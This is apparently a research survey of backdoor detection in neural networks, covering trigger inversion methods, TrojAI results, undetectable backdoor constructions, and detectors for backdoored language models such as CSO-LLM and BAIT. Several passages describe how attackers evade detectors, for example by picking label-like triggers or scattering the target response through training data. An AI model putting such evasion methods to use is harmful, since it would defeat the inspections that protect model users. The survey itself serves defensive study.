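Guo, Li and Liu don't report how many queries AEVA needs in total, but their settings give a lower limit. To score one label, AEVA computes a perturbation for 40 images from each of the other labels, and each gradient estimate takes 200 queries. A single gradient step for all labels therefore requires

$$200 \cdot 40 \cdot N(N-1)$$

queries. This is 720,000 for CIFAR-10, 79 million for CIFAR-100 and 318 million for TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels. A perturbation normally takes many steps, and AEVA also spends queries on finding the boundary between labels. An inspector could save most of this on TinyImageNet by using images from only eight labels, with which AEVA still detected most backdoors. One gradient step would then take about 13 million queries.

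The computation DeBackdoor needs is easier to determine because Popovic and colleagues report its settings and running times. It takes 10,000 steps for each label and tests a new trigger on 32 images at each step, for a total of 320,000 queries per label. The published algorithm also retests the current trigger at every step, which doubles the number of queries, but an implementation can avoid this by storing the previous result.

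On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, the search for a patch trigger took 66 seconds per label for a CIFAR-10 model, 60 seconds for a GTSRB model and 16 seconds for a small MNIST model. Checking every label therefore takes about 11, 43 and 3 minutes respectively, or less with several cards in parallel. Each additional type of trigger needs its own search. The search for a warping trigger took only 18 seconds per label on CIFAR-10, partly because it needs only 1,000 steps.

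DeBackdoor shows that inspection without gradients can be fast when the model runs on the inspector's own hardware. Its patch search on CIFAR-10 takes 11 minutes that way, but would take about nine hours through a service that answers 100 queries per second.

Zhang and colleagues' method needs far fewer queries because it tests a fixed list of simple triggers. The triggers are 144 squares, covering every combination of nine sizes, four positions and four colours. For a model with ten labels and 10 to 20 example images per label, testing every square on every image takes 14,400 to 28,800 queries, or fewer if the method finds a backdoor early. On the 288 TrojAI models, it took about 22 minutes per model on a machine with four Titan Xp graphics cards. On two other batches of 100 TrojAI models, it took 39 and 50 minutes per model.

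The table compares the methods on a task with ten labels:

| Method | What the service must return | Clean images | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D, by Dong and colleagues | All probabilities | 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | 32 million, assuming 1,000 steps and batches of 32 |
| DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues | All probabilities | 32 | 3.2 million per type of trigger |
| AEVA, by Guo, Li and Liu | Predicted label | 400 | At least 720,000 for each gradient step |
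| Fixed list of squares, by Zhang and colleagues | Predicted label and its score | 100 to 200 | Up to 28,800 |

The method that needs the fewest queries also assumes the most about the trigger, that it is either a patch of uniform colour or a known photo filter. B3D assumes nothing about a patch's colours or shape except that the patch is small, but it needs about a thousand times as many queries.

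### How many queries any method needs

These totals are for particular methods, and a better one might need far fewer queries. In *What Response Marginals Miss* (October 2026), Hwang and Seok study the minimum number of queries that any method would need. They count a search as successful if it finds any trigger with a high enough attack success rate, even if the attacker used a different one. They assume that the inspector already knows the target label and can compute for as long as they like between queries.

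As a baseline, they consider an inspector who tries random triggers. If a share $\rho$ of all triggers works and the inspector accepts a probability $\delta$ of failure, it is enough to try

$$L = \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

triggers, each on

$$r = \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta}$$

images. Here $\eta$ is the smallest distance between any trigger's success rate and the required rate, so a small $\eta$ means that borderline triggers need more testing. Suppose that one trigger in 1,000 works, $\delta$ is 5% and $\eta$ is 0.1. The inspector then needs 3,689 triggers and 630 images for each, or about 2.3 million queries. If only one trigger in a million works, the total rises to about 3.6 billion.

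Random search chooses each query without using earlier answers, but a better method would use them. Hwang and Seok prove that the number of queries such a method needs can't be worked out from how well each trigger succeeds and how often each label comes back. They construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW, that match on both measures but need very different numbers of queries.

In the version with 24 possible models, the inspector knows how each model would behave but not which one is the suspect. There are also 24 candidate triggers, each of which works on exactly one model, so the inspector has to identify the model to find a working trigger. Each query stamps one candidate on a fixed image and returns the predicted label.

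Sixteen of the models are numbered from 0 to 15. In the FAST family, some queries make these models return label 1 or label 2 depending on one binary digit of the model's number. Four such queries, one for each digit, identify the model. No method could use fewer, because three queries with two possible answers each can distinguish only eight models.

In the SLOW family, the corresponding queries are much less informative. Among eight of the sixteen models, each query separates at most one from the other seven, so in the worst case the inspector rules out one model at a time and needs seven queries. Hwang and Seok chose the answers of the other eight numbered models so that each query still returns every label as often across the whole family as it does in FAST.

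If the inspector learns only whether the model returned the target label, both families need 23 queries, because every unsuccessful candidate produces the same result and the inspector has to rule out candidates one by one.

The gap widens as the number of possible models $H$ grows. From 12 models upwards, FAST needs $\log_2(2H/3)$ queries, SLOW needs $H/3 - 1$, and the search with yes-or-no answers needs $H - 1$:

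| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Told only whether the target label came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

The number of queries still grows logarithmically for FAST and linearly for SLOW when we allow a fixed probability of failure, as long as it is below one.

Hwang and Seok also built the three smaller versions from real neural networks. They trained a separate CIFAR-10 classifier for every possible model in each family, using 4×4 patterns in the corner of the image as triggers. All 6,048 answers matched the design, and each intended trigger worked on at least 99.97% of test images. The lowest accuracy on clean images was 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the clean network they started from. Trained networks can therefore behave like either family while keeping near-normal accuracy on clean images.

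The budgets of 4 and 7 queries are not comparable with the millions that B3D or DeBackdoor uses, because a real inspector has no list of possible models and usually doesn't know the target label. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary backdoors resemble SLOW, since Hwang and Seok designed both families to make their point.

Existing methods might need fewer queries if they used more of what the model returns. AEVA's gradient estimate records only whether each answer was the target label, and B3D's classification loss depends only on the target label's probability. Neither uses which other label the model predicted. In the FAST family, using that information reduces the number of queries from 23 to 4.

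## How reliable is the detection across kinds of backdoor and in independent tests?

Most of the tests described so far used the kind of backdoor that the inspection methods look for. DeepInspect, TABOR and Neural Cleanse all search for one small trigger that makes the model return a single label when someone adds it to almost any image. Attackers have other options, and each of them breaks part of this description:

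| Assumption | Kind of backdoor that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The trigger is small | Large patches, and faint patterns blended into the whole image |
| The attacker adds it to the image | Colour filters and warping, which transform the image instead |
| The same trigger works on different images | Input-dependent triggers, which the attacker computes separately for each image |
| It works on images of nearly every label | Source-specific backdoors, which respond only to images of certain labels |
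| It leads to one label, or a few | All-to-all backdoors, which turn every label into a different one |

Guo and colleagues also assume that the trigger sits in a corner. Some of these backdoors defeat trigger inversion almost completely, while others have little effect on it.

### Backdoors that respond to one source label

Suppose a trigger makes a network classify handwritten 4s as 5s and has no effect on other digits. About a tenth of the images in a balanced test set are 4s, so stamping the trigger on every image changes only about a tenth of the predictions. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that sends 99% of images to one label. The attacker's trigger doesn't meet that threshold, so the search returns a larger pattern and the infected label no longer stands out.

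Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, tested this case by training 2,160 digit classifiers with backdoors that made them classify 4s as 5s. They varied the trigger, its position and the share of poisoned images. Neural Cleanse flagged only about 18% of the models whose backdoors worked well. It flagged 20.6% when the trigger was shaped like a reversed lambda and 13.2% when it was a random rectangular pattern resembling a QR code.

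Even the 18% detection rate may overstate how well the method works. Karra and colleagues tested no clean models, so the false alarm rate in their test is unknown. With ten labels and normally distributed scores, the usual cutoff would flag about 21% of clean models by chance, so Neural Cleanse may not have detected these backdoors at all.

This was an early result for one method in its original form. Popovic and colleagues later confirmed the weakness, but their own method, DeBackdoor, found most source-specific backdoors. K-Arm also avoids the problem by searching each pair of source and target labels separately.

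### All-to-all backdoors

In an all-to-all attack on digits, the trigger makes the network classify each digit as the next one, so that 0 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 0. Stamping the trigger on every image spreads the predictions evenly over all ten labels. Even if the search found a small trigger for each label, the outlier test would fail because all the labels would be equally infected.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, measured how well Neural Cleanse distinguished infected from clean models for several attacks. They compared it with their own detector, MNTD. The figures are AUROCs:

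| Attack | Neural Cleanse, MNIST | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | MNTD, MNIST | MNTD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, one target label | 0.92 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Blended pattern, one target label | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Trojaning attack | 0.50 or less | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Latent backdoor | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| All-to-all | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A latent backdoor stays inactive until the customer adapts the model to a new task.

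Xu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 need some caution. Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing in their tests, even with small patches, but was 95% accurate when Dong and colleagues tested it on the same dataset. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models classified only about 61% of clean images correctly. Small changes to an image can easily alter the output of such an inaccurate model, so clean labels may have had small triggers too.

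The MNIST models were 98% accurate and give a clearer comparison. Blending the trigger into the image hardly affected Neural Cleanse, but the all-to-all attack reduced its detection to chance. The poor result for the Trojaning attack is harder to explain, since Wang and colleagues had detected that attack in two face-recognition models.

MNTD avoids searching for a trigger. It is a classifier that judges other classifiers:

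1. The inspector trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 infected ones for the same task, using a small set of clean data. The infected models have randomly chosen triggers and target labels.
2. The inspector feeds ten inputs to each model and joins its outputs into one list of numbers.
3. A small network learns to tell from this list whether a model is infected. The same training also adjusts the ten inputs so that the answers become as informative as possible.
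4. To inspect a suspect model, the inspector sends it the ten inputs and passes the answers to the small network.

All the infected models in step 1 had a single target label, yet MNTD also detected all-to-all backdoors almost perfectly. The model's outputs therefore contain enough evidence to detect such a backdoor. Neural Cleanse misses it because it looks for a single label with an unusually small trigger.

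The preparation took about 14 hours for MNIST, but inspecting a model afterwards took three milliseconds. The method therefore suits a marketplace that checks many models for the same task better than a customer with one model. An attacker who obtains the small network can train a backdoored model to evade it. A variant gives this network fixed random weights and trains only the ten inputs. Against attackers who know the method but not the random weights, the variant scored between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task and the trigger.

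Xu and colleagues left DeepInspect out of the comparison because Chen and colleagues had not released its code. Xu's group expected it to fail on all-to-all attacks, since it also assumes that the trigger sends inputs from all other labels to one target, but they did not test this. The evidence on other kinds of backdoor comes mainly from Neural Cleanse and later methods.

### Large, warped and input-dependent triggers

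Neural Cleanse and AEVA both had trouble with large patches. DeepInspect detected them, but only its inventors have tested this.

No patch can reproduce a warp, so DeBackdoor uses a separate template for warps. A method can also look for the trigger's effect inside the network. FeatureRE, from the Purdue team in IARPA's TrojAI programme, relies on the observation that a trigger pushes the internal representations of very different images in a common direction. It searches for an image transformation that has this effect. It was 93% accurate across several datasets and attacks, including BadNets and the warping attack WaNet.

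Searching for one fixed pattern can reveal a backdoor even when its trigger varies with the input. In this way, DeBackdoor could recognise models infected with LIRA, which uses such triggers.

Attackers have also designed backdoors specifically to resist trigger inversion.

### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

The TrojAI programme ran a much larger test of detection methods. Its test team trained 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them with backdoors, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme began with image classifiers and later added object detectors, text models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

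For each round, the test team trained new models and divided them into three sets. It published the first set, with labels, so that the competing teams could develop their software. NIST kept the other two on its own servers and ran the teams' software there without network access. A team could submit a new version about every twelve hours, so it might gradually tune its software to the second set, the test models. The third set was a check on this. In the fourth round, detectors did not do much better on the test models than on the third set, so such tuning does not explain their scores.

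The early image models classified artificial traffic signs placed on street photographs. Many of the backdoors were source-specific, with a coloured polygon on the sign as the trigger. To make sure a model learned the combination of sign and trigger, the test team also put the polygon on other signs and left their labels unchanged. Some triggers worked only in a particular position or colour. Others were photo filters that changed the whole image. A model could have up to four triggers.

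The teams had to return a probability $p$ that a model was infected. At first, the main score was the cross-entropy,

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for an infected model and 0 for a clean one. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.69, and lower is better. A detector that gives a clean model a probability of 90% scores 2.3 on it, and one that gives it 99.9% scores 6.9, although both make the same mistake. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme later switched to the AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

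### How trigger inversion scored

Reese and colleagues report results for trigger inversion by up to three teams in each round. The last column gives the best result they report for methods that look for unusual patterns in the weights:

| Round | Best trigger inversion | Other teams' trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71, 0.88 | – |
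| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65, 0.91 | – |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61, 0.90 | – |
| Text, five rounds, 2021–22 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.94 | 0.77 (January 2022 round only) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | 0.86 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | 0.75 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | – | 0.72 |

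They also list AUROCs of 1.00 for two rounds with game-playing agents and one with large language models. But the method for the game-playing agents measured how their decisions responded to small changes in the input, without reconstructing a trigger, so those two scores provide little evidence about how reliable trigger inversion is.

They conclude that trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds and was arguably the programme's most successful approach. A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 still makes many errors. If the scores of clean and infected models were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would find about 60% of the infected ones. Half of the models in TrojAI were infected. If only one in a hundred were, as might be the case for models that people download, only about one in nine of the models this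 detector flagged would have a backdoor.

Results also differ widely between teams. In February 2021, three trigger inversion methods scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 on the same models. A buyer who hears that someone inspected a model by trigger inversion therefore knows little about how thorough the inspection was.

### Why it worked in some rounds and not in others

Reese and colleagues attribute the good results to the triggers fitting the methods' assumptions that a trigger is consistent and small in its effect on the network's internal features. They expect problems when a trigger is complex or resembles ordinary data, when several triggers lead to one label, and when the search takes too much computation. They don't say which of these problems accounts for the low score on network traffic, or why they list no trigger inversion results for the remaining eight detection rounds.

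Existing scanners were too slow for object detection. A backdoor there can affect any object in the picture, so the search must also consider which object carries the trigger and which predicted box it changes. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN first tries all boxes for a few steps and then continues only with the most promising ones, which takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 models from both rounds, it was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

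The teams also had published models that they knew to be clean or backdoored, which an ordinary inspector lacks. TopoTrigger, from a team led by SRI International, searches for several different triggers per model and favours those that form a single connected shape, much as TABOR penalises scattered ones. It then uses a classifier trained on triggers from the published models instead of an outlier test. Its accuracy rose by about 10% each time the number of those models increased tenfold. A customer with one suspect model and no labelled examples should expect worse results.

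Labelled examples help less when the suspect model is of a new kind. The test team took three of the first four image rounds and ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. The SRI team's detectors from the February 2021 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. Some of the Purdue team's detectors from the same round did well on the August 2020 models too, and reasonably well on those from December.

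Detectors in the September 2022 round had more trouble with patches than with photo filters, although filters change every pixel and would be expected to be hard to find. The detectors' accuracy on infected models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter. This result covers 96 detectors from six teams, some of which analysed weights, so it doesn't show that trigger inversion in particular finds filters easily.

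### What weight analysis did better

In the September 2022 round, the best weight analysis scored 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger inversion. It joins all of a model's weights into one list and subtracts those of a reference model with the same architecture. It then picks the 1,000 differences that best separate clean from infected models in the published set and trains a linear classifier on them.

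Subtracting a reference model's weights works well if the suspect models all began as copies of the same public model. Brief retraining changes the weights only slightly, so the subtraction leaves little besides the changes from retraining. Models that each start from random weights have no such reference, and Reese and colleagues found trigger inversion better suited to them.

Weight analysis also needs many labelled models that resemble the suspect model. In the February 2023 round, which mixed several datasets and architectures, the linear classifier scored at most 0.56 and another method based on weight statistics scored 0.75, compared with 0.93 for ODSCAN. But weight analysis is very fast, and the TrojAI teams suggest using it to screen models before running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. When trigger inversion finds a working trigger, others can check it, whereas weight analysis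 gives only a probability.

### Natural triggers in clean models

Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major issue throughout the programme. Many came from natural triggers, small patterns that change the predictions of a model nobody has tampered with. For example, a model may have learned the shortcut that animals on grass are usually cows. A patch of grass could then make it label other animals as cows, and a search for triggers would find that patch.

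The test team tried to keep natural triggers out of its clean models by training them for high accuracy and robustness to adversarial examples. Natural triggers were common in the August 2020 round, where the models lacked this robustness training. In clean object detectors, a patch can succeed on more than half of the images. The candidates that ODSCAN found for planted triggers often succeeded on only 50% to 70%, so the success rate alone could not distinguish them from patches that work on clean models. ODSCAN also compares how confident the model is in its predictions.

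Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, tries to recognise natural triggers by what they change inside the network. Suppose a face-recognition model tells Alex and Brian apart only by their noses. A pattern that turns Alex into Brian by imitating Brian's nose exploits a real difference between them, while a yellow square on the cheek does not. Ex-Ray applies this idea to neurons:

1. It finds the smallest group of neurons in one layer that accounts for the difference between two labels. Exchanging these neurons' activations between images of the two labels must also exchange the predictions.
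2. It does the same for images of one label with and without the candidate trigger.
3. If the two groups overlap substantially, it treats the candidate as natural and doesn't report a backdoor.

Adding this check improved accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse and by 17% to 41% for ABS, the method that stimulates individual neurons. But it could also wrongly rule out a planted trigger that resembles features of the target label.

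Whether a natural trigger counts as a false alarm depends on what the inspection is for. One view is that the trigger's origin doesn't matter, because a small sticker that makes a car ignore a stop sign is just as dangerous whether an attacker planted the weakness or the model learned it by accident. Reese and colleagues partly take this view in their summary, saying that attackers could exploit natural triggers like planted ones and that detection methods can help find and fix such flaws.

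The opposing view is that an inspection for backdoors should reveal tampering. Clean models commonly have patterns that mislead them, so a test that counts every such pattern would reject honest suppliers along with dishonest ones. A planted backdoor is a reason to distrust the supplier and everything else they delivered, whereas a natural one calls for better training data. Patching a clean model may also lower its accuracy. An attacker who plants a trigger can also choose an inconspicuous one and know in advance that it works, while an attacker who relies on a natural trigger must first find one.

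There is a stronger case for counting natural triggers in a safety-critical system if they are small and work reliably on real images. An inspector could report a trigger's size and success rate without determining its origin. But a pattern that covers the digits on a speed-limit sign isn't a vulnerability in any useful sense, because a person couldn't read the sign either.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

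Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors escape every test that runs in a reasonable time. One of their constructions defeats an inspector who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that checks whether small details of the input encode a valid signature, and changes the prediction if they do. To find even one input on which this model differs from the clean one, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. An inspector who can read the weights might notice the added component. The researchers proved that a backdoor can escape this inspector too, but only for certain simple kinds of model, such as networks with one hidden layer of random weights.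 In that construction, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard have no efficient solution.

The theorems show that passing inspection by queries can't, in general, guarantee that a model is clean. They don't make ordinary backdoors undetectable, and the result for inspectors who can read the weights doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way. A customer can still try defences that don't depend on detection, such as supervising the training and the random numbers it uses, or adding noise to each input in the hope of destroying the signature.

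## Does the approach carry over to language models and image-text models?

DeepInspect, TABOR and Neural Cleanse rely on two properties of image classifiers. Pixel values are continuous, so an optimiser can improve a candidate trigger in small steps. The labels also form a fixed list, so the inspector can generate a candidate for each label and compare the results.

Image-text models that sort photographs into classes have both properties. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token cannot change by a small amount. A language model that chooses between set answers, such as "positive" and "negative", still has a list of labels, so the main change it needs is a different way to search for triggers. A model that writes freely has no such list, so the inspector must also work out which response the attacker wants.

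### An image-text model with a list of classes

CLIP turns images and text into vectors. To classify a photograph, it picks the class name whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. Customers often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves its two encoders unchanged and trains a small network that supplies part of the text input for each image. An attacker who does the tuning can plant a backdoor in this small network, where testing the encoders would not reveal it.

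*CLIP-Inspector* searches for one trigger per class, as Neural Cleanse does. Each candidate $\delta$ is a faint pattern over the whole image. If $l_c(x)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and class $c$, the search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \ne c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

The bracket is how far the score of class $c$ exceeds the highest score of any other class, and the constraint limits the change to any pixel value to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. CLIP-Inspector limits all candidates to the same strength and compares how well they work, rather than comparing their sizes.

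The set $D$ contains 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes, and a single pass through them is enough. The success rate of the reconstructed triggers dropped by 5–10% with 500 photographs and by 50–60% with 100.

The test covered ten datasets, each with one clean model and four infected ones. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models as clean or infected and identified the right target class in 37 of the 40 infected ones. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, a newer trigger inversion method. The three errors were a false alarm on a model for aircraft types and missed backdoors in models for textures and satellite images. All three tasks have classes that are hard to tell apart.

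This comparison puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because it looks for a small patch, and three of the four attacks change the whole image. The limit of 4/255 is also the limit that BadCLIP, one of the attacks, uses for its own trigger. Each scan covered at most 50 candidate classes, which always included the true target. A scan took less than an hour on one A100 graphics card, so at the same rate a model with 1,000 classes could take up to 20 hours.

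Retraining the models on correctly labelled images containing the reconstructed trigger lowered the average attack success rate from 84% to 6% without reducing accuracy. Unlike detection, retraining needs labelled images.

### Searching through words

A language model used as a classifier still has a list of labels to score, but its input is discrete tokens, so there is no gradient over pixels to follow. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences. Text also introduces false candidates, because ordinary words can shift the label. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes even a clean model towards "positive", so a search for effective words will find words like this first.

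Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, address both problems. They measure how well a candidate $z$ works for label $t$ by the average margin

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{s \ne t}\sum_{x \in D_s}\big[p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big]$$

where $D_s$ contains clean texts with label $s$, and $D_{-t}$ contains all those with a label other than $t$. The margin is 1 if the model is certain of the correct label for every text, and −1 if the candidate makes it certain of $t$. To this they add a penalty $\lambda K_t(z)$. $K_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal activations for the candidate and for clean texts with label $t$. A word like "magnificent" resembles positive reviews and receives a high penalty, while a neutral trigger does not.

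The search builds triggers one token at a time:

1. It removes tokens that the original model, before fine-tuning, already associates strongly with one of the labels.
2. It scores every remaining token by $M_t + \lambda K_t$ and keeps the 20 with the lowest scores.
3. It extends each of the 20 with every available token, tries the possible orders, and again keeps the best 20.
4. It stops at three tokens.

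This requires a few million candidates instead of 27 trillion. It needs no gradients, but the penalty uses the model's activations, which an online service does not normally return.

To decide whether a model is infected, Li and colleagues take the five best candidate triggers for each label. They measure the share of the other label's texts that these triggers flip, and the margin of the flips. If both figures are unusually large for one label compared with the other, they report a backdoor.

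They fine-tuned ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to judge film reviews, and then tested them. Five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five infected models. They list three-token results for two models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other.

The two measurements separated the five infected labels from the other fifteen in the test. But Li and colleagues don't give a numerical cutoff fixed beforehand, and they tested only one trigger on one small architecture.

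### CSO-LLM

Four of the same five researchers improved the penalty in *CSO-LLM*. Instead of asking whether the trigger itself resembles the target label, they ask whether it moves other texts towards that label. With $\phi(x)$ for the model's internal representation of a text, the new penalty is

$$C_t(z) = \operatorname*{average}_{x \in D_{-t},\; x' \in D_t}\; \cos\big(\phi(x,z) - \phi(x),\;\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

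The first difference is the change that the candidate causes in the text's representation, and the second is the difference between the representations of the original text and a genuine text with the target label. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review makes its representation more like that of a positive review, so the two differences point in similar directions. The planted trigger changes the model's answer without moving the representation towards that of a positive review. Ex-Ray uses a similar idea to recognise natural triggers in images.

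In one infected Flan-T5-small model, "seriously" ranked 830th and "Effective" ranked first by margin alone. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. A list of forbidden words would probably have excluded "seriously", which was part of the real trigger, because the infected model gave the word on its own at least a 98% probability of being positive.

One version of CSO-LLM searches through tokens as before. The other uses gradient descent on the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so it can take small steps as the 2019 methods did. Its result may not correspond to any real word, so this version detects a backdoor but doesn't recover the trigger. On a Qwen3-0.6B model with two labels, the vector search took 20 minutes on an A100 and the token search took 1,400 minutes, or almost a day.

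The tests used two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the meaningless "mb", in models that judged the sentiment of reviews or sorted questions into seven topics. A detection counted only if it named the right target label:

| Model and task | Infected models found, token search | Infected models found, vector search | False alarms, token search | False alarms, vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
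| Flan-T5-small, sentiment | 77 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Flan-T5-small, topics | 38 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Flan-T5-large, sentiment | 70 of 80 | 65 of 80 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Flan-T5-large, topics | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 75 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
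| Qwen3-4B, sentiment | 37 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 38 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Overall, the token search found 93% of the infected models and raised false alarms on 6% of the clean ones. It needs the penalty: without it, the same search flagged at least eight of the ten clean models in every row. The advantage over older methods is less consistent. PICCOLO, a 2022 method that also optimises token vectors, found only 1 of the 40 infected Qwen3-4B topic models. But on Qwen3-0.6B sentiment models it found 71 of 80 with no false alarms, slightly better than CSO-LLM's vector search.

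The token search also recovered most of the trigger tokens. Each setting had ten models with the three-token trigger, and the search found between 22 and 30 of their 30 tokens. Without the penalty, it found at most 15.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target label. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", though they found most or all of those with "magnificent" alone. The stronger attack is easier to notice, because other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. ONION, a filter that removes words that don't fit the surrounding text, also caught this attack.

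The inspector chooses the layer for $\phi$ and the weight $\lambda$ by fine-tuning 20 copies of the suspect model and planting a known backdoor in ten of them. CSO-LLM therefore needs the model's weights and some clean labelled texts.

### When the model writes freely

A backdoored chatbot might respond to its trigger with a sentence of propaganda or a command that deletes a database. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token responses, so the inspector can't search for a trigger for each one.

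In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and the response together. They planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B and ran four optimisers for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and response had a loss of 0.1.

BAIT therefore looks only for the response. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those of its own answer. If an attacker trains it to write "We have kidnapped you", it learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have", and it partly retains this habit when the trigger is absent. The inspector can use it as follows:

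1. Append one token from the vocabulary to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts, and add the most probable token.
3. If several tokens are about equally plausible, look one step further ahead. If the model is very uncertain, give up on this beginning.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens and record their average probability, the Q-score.
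5. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and report a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Looking ahead matters in the kidnapping example. After "We", the infected model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" 17%. But after "We have", it gave "kidnapped" a probability of 99%, while the most probable continuation of "We are" had 17%.

Like the 2019 methods, BAIT looks for an extreme score, but it scores each possible first token of the response where those methods score labels. It uses a fixed cutoff instead of the MAD test and does not reconstruct the trigger.

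On open models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger inversion methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to free text. It also came first in TrojAI's round 19, on large language models. An attacker can evade BAIT by scattering parts of the target response through ordinary training answers. This pushed the Q-score just below 0.9, but only after the attacker altered 40% of the training data and reduced the quality of the model's answers by a third.

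Independent results are less favourable. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that BAIT detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the infected models in three families, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. BAIT often chose harmless phrases with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which phrases were suspicious.

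Their own method recovers the trigger from training data the model has memorized. Infected models often reproduce their poisoned training examples when given only the formatting tokens that normally precede a user's message. The method collects 510 such outputs and extracts recurring phrases. It then tests which phrases sharply change the model's answers, make them unusually predictable, and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt inside the network.

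This method found 36 of 41 models with a fixed target response and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It needs the model files, including the attention weights. The approach is less promising when the trigger is a subject or a manner of writing instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it.

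### Inspection through a commercial interface

BAIT needs token probabilities but no weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three older OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. BAIT detected all three and recovered the exact target response in two. If a service returns only text, the inspector needs another method:

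| Method | Type of model | Access | What the inspector must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIP-Inspector* | Image-text classifier | Weights and gradients | Unlabelled images and a list of possible target classes |
| Token search by Li and colleagues | Language classifier | Probabilities and activations | Clean labelled texts and the original model |
| *CSO-LLM* | Language classifier | Weights | Clean labelled texts |
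| Memory search by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Free text | Model files | A test for the unwanted behaviour |
| BAIT, by Shen and colleagues | Free text | Token probabilities | 20 ordinary prompts |
| CodeScan | Program code | Text only | The kinds of security flaw to look for |
| ICLScan | Free text | Text only | The type of target response |
| Self-feeding | Free text | Text only | A way to recognise malicious output |

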